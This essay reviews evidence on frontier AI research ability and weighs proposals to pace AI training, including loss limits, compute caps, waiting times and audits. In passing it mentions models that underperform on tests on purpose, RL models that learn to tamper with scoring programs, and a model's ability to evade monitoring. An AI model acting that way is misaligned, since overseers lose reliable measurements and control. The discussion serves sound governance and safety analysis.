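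Passing one of these projects requires much less than doing a job. Mazeika's group left out work that required talking to people, and each brief contained everything the agent needed. Brand and Burnham therefore expect even very high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results. In a small test that supports this view, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for employees. One research group's tasks are a narrow sample, but they came with the context that freelance briefs leave out.

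### Research judgment

If models generalize badly, as Sutskever complains, the weakness should show up clearly in research, where last year's answers are of limited use. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can choose good experiments, using eight newly written problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a small language model. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. The model has 40 hours on one H100 chip. The coding agent is the same in every run, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer.

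Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as the best human, so it typically needed about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. With only eight problems, the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.4 times. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout, so the recent acceleration has mainly been in how quickly they reach a good result.

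The coding agent stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the trend. Extra reasoning may have helped a little. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the margin of error includes no gain. Most of the trend must come from how labs trained the newer models, but the test can't separate the effect of larger pretraining runs from that of more RL.

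The researchers classified 540 model submissions and found no invented components, meaning ones that appear nowhere in the literature. The human entries contained none either, so the result doesn't clearly support the critics. Like the better models, the experts mostly combined known methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

Two other results cast more doubt on the expectation that models will take over research. When Opus 5.0 worked on a version of four problems without knowing how its work would be scored, its efficiency fell by about half. The sample was too small to rule out chance, and no human tried that version, but real research usually lacks a clear score. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than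 that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The test also didn't require anyone to decide which problem was worth solving.

### Learning on the job

TasteVal tests learning from experience to a small extent, because a model has to use the results of its first experiments to design later ones. Newer models do this better. After 30 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. But the model's parameters don't change during a run, and it keeps nothing for the next one. A model that forgets each project when it ends would still fail Patel's 2025 test, which requires a video editor to learn his preferences over six months.

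In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but still can't be his video editor. He still believes that weak learning holds models back at work, and that they remain worse than people at almost everything outside a few areas with checkable results. This is one user's judgment, but he made it while arguing that superintelligence is close, so he had no reason to exaggerate the weakness.

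In the other tests in this section, the model starts every task afresh, so high scores are weak evidence that it can learn over months. A direct test would give a model the same job for ten weeks and compare its work in the last week with its work in the first. A new copy of the model, given only the notes from those ten weeks, could then do the last week's tasks too. If the copy did as well as the original, good notes would be enough, as supporters of the present method expect. If both fell behind a human recruit who had started on the same day as the original, Sutton and Patel would have good evidence that something was still missing.

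This prediction of failure has held up best. It supports the claim that the present combination of pretraining, RL and inference compute isn't enough for general intelligence, but not the claim that neural networks could never achieve it, which neither Sutton nor Patel made.

### How two forecasts moved

Patel changed his forecast in November 2026, although he had not concluded that models had learned how to learn. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

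Patel's main reason is a comparison with mathematics. Current models are good at well-defined problems that reward persistence and wide knowledge, and he thinks AI research consists largely of such problems. Mathematicians want understanding, so settling many conjectures gives them only part of what they want, whereas AI labs mainly want a method that trains a better model and don't much mind if nobody knows why it works. He argues that automated researchers could compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, and that the resulting systems would be generally capable in the way people are.

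He also cites signs that this has begun. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its extensive use of AI. At OpenAI, the researchers who used internal coding agents most went from about $1,000 worth of use a day to over $7,000 during the summer.

Cindy Wu objects to his forecast in a post on X, arguing that someone has to define a good measure of progress before a model can improve on it, and that this is most of the work. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as pretraining loss, and that another would be how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. The TasteVal result partly supports Wu, because efficiency seemed to fall by half when the model had to guess the measure, but it also partly supports Patel, because the model still made progress.

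Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI will set off a feedback loop in which better models use a fixed stock of chips far more efficiently to build still better ones. He doesn't deny that AI helps with research, but he thinks there isn't enough evidence that the loop would continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who argued the other side, puts the chance above 50%.

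Erdil's forecast has moved too. In 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected the full automation of remote work to take about another 30 years. His newer forecast is roughly 15 years earlier, though the two may not cover exactly the same work. He and a colleague had also discussed Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things that are easy for people are hard for machines, in an Epoch AI podcast episode. They gave agency and common sense as examples. The errors on Humanity's First Exam fit that pattern well.

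Patel and Erdil agree on much of what current models can do, but they disagree about whether narrow progress in AI research will fix the other weaknesses. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from Kokotajlo's group, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at choosing experiments grows as fast in a frontier lab as it did on eight small problems. Erdil's predictions for 2027 will be easier to check. He expects robots that can fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games store.

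## What a limit on training would achieve

If AI begins to speed up its own development, as Patel expects, labs and governments will have less time to decide how to restrain it. Leicht thinks somebody will try to pace AI soon, and warns that policymakers will choose a flawed mechanism if nobody works out a good one first. Policymakers could limit the computation used in one training run, the pretraining loss of a base model, or the measured ability of a finished model. They could also make a lab wait between training a model and using it.

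| Limit on | Measurement | Possible checker | Main weakness | Progress that continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per run | Operations used to train one model | Auditors with records of chip use | Better methods get more ability from the same computation | New methods, better data, longer reasoning |
| Pretraining loss | A base model's error on a shared test text | A third party that keeps the text secret | A lab can raise the loss without weakening the model | RL, longer reasoning, research on pretraining |
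| Measured ability | A finished model's test scores | A government agency or licensed testers | Tests miss new abilities, and a model may underperform on purpose | Everything below the threshold, and research on methods |
| Waiting time | Dates when training ended and research use began | Evaluators embedded in the lab | A lab can use the model secretly | Training itself, and research with older models |

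A regulator can estimate a run's computation before it starts from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, while the other three measurements aren't available that early. But if the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a lab limited to 10²⁶ FLOP could do after one year what would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. A METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers loss to computation as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

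Measured ability is closest to what people worry about, but a lab learns a model's score only after much of the training. Although the lab can test checkpoints along the way, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, a limit on measured ability works better as a rule about using models than about training them.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes two limits on the models a lab can use for AI research, a lag and a freeze. Under a three-month lag, the lab can use models that are at least three months old, or newer ones that are no more capable than those, so the permitted level of ability keeps rising. Under a freeze, it can't use any model above a fixed level of ability. Either rule can apply to the lab alone or to its customers as well. If it applies only to the lab, a rival could buy access to a new model and use it for AI research before its developer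 was allowed to.

### The drawbacks of a limit on loss

Pachocki's proposal for common limits has had the most scrutiny. He named four drawbacks himself, which Larsen and colleagues list.

One problem with a limit on loss is that losses are hard to compare across labs. Suppose a file of code has a total loss of 750. A lab whose tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens reports a loss of 0.75 per token, and a lab whose tokenizer splits it into 1,500 reports 0.50. Under a common limit of 0.70, only the second lab would seem to have broken the limit, although both models predict the file equally well. Davidmanheim raised this problem on the day of the proposal. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for it wasn't hard, and Larsen's group agrees.

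A second drawback is that loss isn't tied to tests a developer could act on. A developer can learn what to guard against from a test showing that a model can break into a bank's network, but not from a loss of 0.70. A third drawback is that loss doesn't reflect improvements made outside pretraining. The last is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so nobody knows how much progress remains beyond a given limit. Larsen and colleagues think the second and last drawbacks matter only for deciding when to slow down, and they would slow down now.

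Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, makes three objections, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The first, which expands on Pachocki's point about later training, is that a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

His second objection is that a lab could easily game the limit by changing its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. In an extreme example from Larsen's group, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text with a Z in it is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler change would also work. Suppose one token in 100 is a punctuation mark to which the model assigns a probability of 50%, and the lab trains it to assign 0.1% instead. The average loss rises by 0.01 × ln(500),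 or about 0.062, so a model with a loss of 0.70 would look like one with a loss of 0.76.

Auditors could catch a trick like this by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to see whether its loss quickly drops. Some cases would be harder to judge, such as a lab that adopts an odd tokenizer for its own reasons. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, thinks loss is very easy to game. Davidmanheim replied that it would be harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a lab deliberately sabotaged its score on a particular text.

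Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward more reinforcement learning (RL), which he thinks is more likely to make a model behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practices and gets a score, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. If an environment gives full marks to a model that tampers with the scoring program, for example, the model learns to tamper. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that more RL "may be a more dangerous path".

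This objection is serious, but labs were already scaling up RL even with no limit on pretraining. A limit would add risk only through any extra RL it caused. A rule could reduce that risk by also requiring outside checks on RL environments.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and track three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining them with Amodei's waiting time. A few days earlier, thezvi had complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but hadn't named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan's list partly answers that complaint, though each measure would still need a threshold. The ability to evade monitoring is the measure most closely tied to the purpose of a limit, because regulators could let models become more capable as monitoring improved.

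Larsen and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accept most of these criticisms but would still welcome a limit on loss. They argue that the limit would be incomplete because it misses the gains from later training, but that this would do harm only if the limit replaced a better rule. They expect people to notice blatant gaming, and think labs could amend the standard once it existed. They would want a reasonable third party to adjudicate, which Pachocki's post doesn't provide for.

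They also concede it is plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still more capable AI without crossing the limit. If so, a limit on loss has come too late to do much by itself.

### How much time a limit on loss would buy

Pachocki expects new abilities at a loss of 0.70, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.76. Lowering the loss that far would take about 4.6 months at the 2026 pace that Cotra and Denain found (0.156 a year), or about 2.7 years at the earlier pace (0.022 a year).

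The value of a halt depends just as much on the pace. If OpenAI had to stay at 0.76 for a year, the halt would prevent a fall to about 0.60 at the fast pace, but only to 0.74 at the slow pace.

A training limit that kept loss from falling wouldn't stop models from becoming more capable. If ability at a fixed loss keeps rising 52% as fast as at the frontier, as Ivanov estimated for open-weight models, then after a year under the limit, models would be about as capable as they would otherwise have been after 6.2 months. The limit would have delayed progress by a little less than six months, though with Ivanov's margins of error the delay could be anywhere from three to eight months.

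Ivanov concludes that if the finding also holds for the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Labs that couldn't improve their base models would move researchers and chips to post-training, and ability would then rise faster than it did in his data. But if post-training needs ever better base models to keep working, progress would slow by more than half once labs had got what they could from the old ones. Ivanov points out that halving the speed is better than nothing and may even be the right amount.

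### What builds up under a limit

An overhang is progress that a lab has made but can't use until a limit ends. Larsen and colleagues consider it one of the main problems with a limit on loss, because labs could keep looking for better training methods. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised the same concern.

Suppose a limit lasts 12 months and a frontier run takes three. The catch-up would go like this:

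1. Before the limit, each new model uses the best methods known when its training starts.
2. During the limit, researchers test new methods on small models but can't use them in a frontier run. If research continues at full speed, they store up 12 months of better methods.
3. When the limit ends, the lab starts a run that uses all of them at once.
4. The new model arrives in month 15. It is as capable as the model the lab would have had in month 15 without a limit.

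In this case, catching up cancels the whole delay. The world has weaker models for about a year, then gets a year's progress in one release. Safety researchers get more time, but they can't study any of the models in between.

Some delay remains if the limit also slows research. If researchers work at half speed during those 12 months, they develop only six months' worth of methods, and the new model is six months behind where it would have been. Research might slow because the lab has no stronger models to help with it, or because researchers can see the value of some methods only in large runs. The delay lasts only if the lab doesn't make up the lost time later by working faster than normal.

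Larsen's group argues that even an overhang that leads to a full catch-up does net harm only if the faster progress afterward does more damage than the extra time prevented. A lab also might never use its stored methods all at once. If regulators raised the limit each month by one month's normal progress, models would stay a year behind for as long as the rule lasted.

Under other limits, labs store up different things. If a lab has to move chips from research to serving customers, it can move them back when the rule ends. A required waiting time leaves a lab with finished models that it isn't using. Labs can put these to use soonest, since better methods help only after another training run. A limit on loss creates a slightly smaller overhang than one on all abilities, because labs can use their post-training improvements right away. Larsen and colleagues would like Pachocki's proposal much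 more if it also restricted research into pretraining methods.

### Limiting research and checking the chips

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes restricting research by capping the share of a company's computing that goes to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a lab uses 64% of its computing for this research and 19% to serve customers. A 15% cap would free more than three-quarters of the research computing for customers and safety work.

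Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. Stein-Perlman also prefers this kind of cap to limits on individual models. He argues that labs otherwise keep accumulating better methods, and that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

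The hard part of setting a limit is deciding which work it covers. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would take computing power away from safety research and from customers. Westover and Sheffield value public access because it spreads power and lets people see what models can do.

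Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which chips it used and how long it ran. People and AI systems would then classify the jobs. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it hadn't counted as capability research. An outside auditor would verify the report.

In their longer web version, Dean and Larsen admit that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A lab might use computing outside the system or misclassify its research. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total computing, a lab that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the rule allowed. The cap would be weaker but still useful, since the lab would be using only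 about a third as much as before.

The same records would help enforce the other limits. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on research needs them, even one that doesn't mention computing. For example, a lab could evade a waiting time simply by running its new model on chips that nobody monitors. He suggests starting with the disclosures, so that a company that says it is slowing down can prove it.

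In their comparison, elifland and romeo rate a cap on research computing as about equal to or slightly better than a lag or freeze. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag or freeze has more effect in the long run. If one turns out to be much easier to get adopted, they would push for that one.

### Rivals outside the limit

A limit restrains only the labs that accept it, and the others aren't far behind. Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag in hacking ability. Amodei usually estimates the American lead over Chinese developers at no more than six to twelve months.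 Raschka's figure leaves out models the leading labs haven't released, so their real lead is longer.

If a limit halved the leaders' speed and a rival continued at full speed, the rival would close a three-month gap in six months and a 12-month gap in two years. That assumes the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leaders. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones (distillation) and would have weaker models to learn from. They would also have less advanced methods and models to steal. If the rival slowed to three-quarters of its normal speed as a result, it would take a year to close the three-month gap.

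This argument is strongest while the rival is behind. Once the rival has caught up, it no longer has a better American model to copy, but American labs still have to obey the limit. The argument also depends on the leaders keeping their stored methods secret. Stein-Perlman warns that if China stole many of them, the slowdown would probably end suddenly.

Labs inside the agreement would also be tempted to break it, because each would gain most by exceeding the limit while the others respected it. This temptation would grow with the overhang. A lab that defected in the first month would have one month of unused methods to exploit, but after a year it would have up to 12 months' worth. Raising the limit in small, frequent steps would keep the gain from cheating smaller.

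A lab will find it easier to keep to a limit if it can see that its rivals are complying. The Rupture Brief points out that under OpenAI's proposal, each lab would score itself on its own private code. Kaplan's response includes embedded evaluators. Checking Chinese labs would require an agreement between governments. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing.

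### Thresholds and antitrust law

Laws often use training computation to decide which models they cover. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting reinforcement learning and other later training. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were below that level. A company with a model over the threshold still has duties under the law, but its smaller models can fall outside the requirements for frontier models, however capable they are.

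Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the European Union already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The lower threshold would cover more of today's capable models, but at Epoch AI's sixfold rate, in about 15 months a lab could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model using 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also cover weak models, such as Meta's largest Llama 3 model from 2024, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

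A law could avoid part of this problem by covering companies instead of models. SB 53 already places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A law could instead base its threshold on a company's total research computing, which Larsen and Dean's disclosures would reveal. Such a law would still cover a lab that built a very capable model with a small final training run.

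American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among AI companies to limit training could look like one because it is a promise not to build better products. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

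The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, and executives can express similar opinions in public without having done that. Pachocki's common limits would be much easier to challenge, because developers would explicitly commit not to cross them. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November for *AI & Antitrust*, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

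A lab that delays its own training run without consulting its competitors, as Anthropic says it did in November, takes little antitrust risk. Labs also take little risk when they follow a waiting period that a legislature imposes on each company separately. The legal risk is greatest for voluntary agreements between labs, which are also the quickest way to get a common limit.
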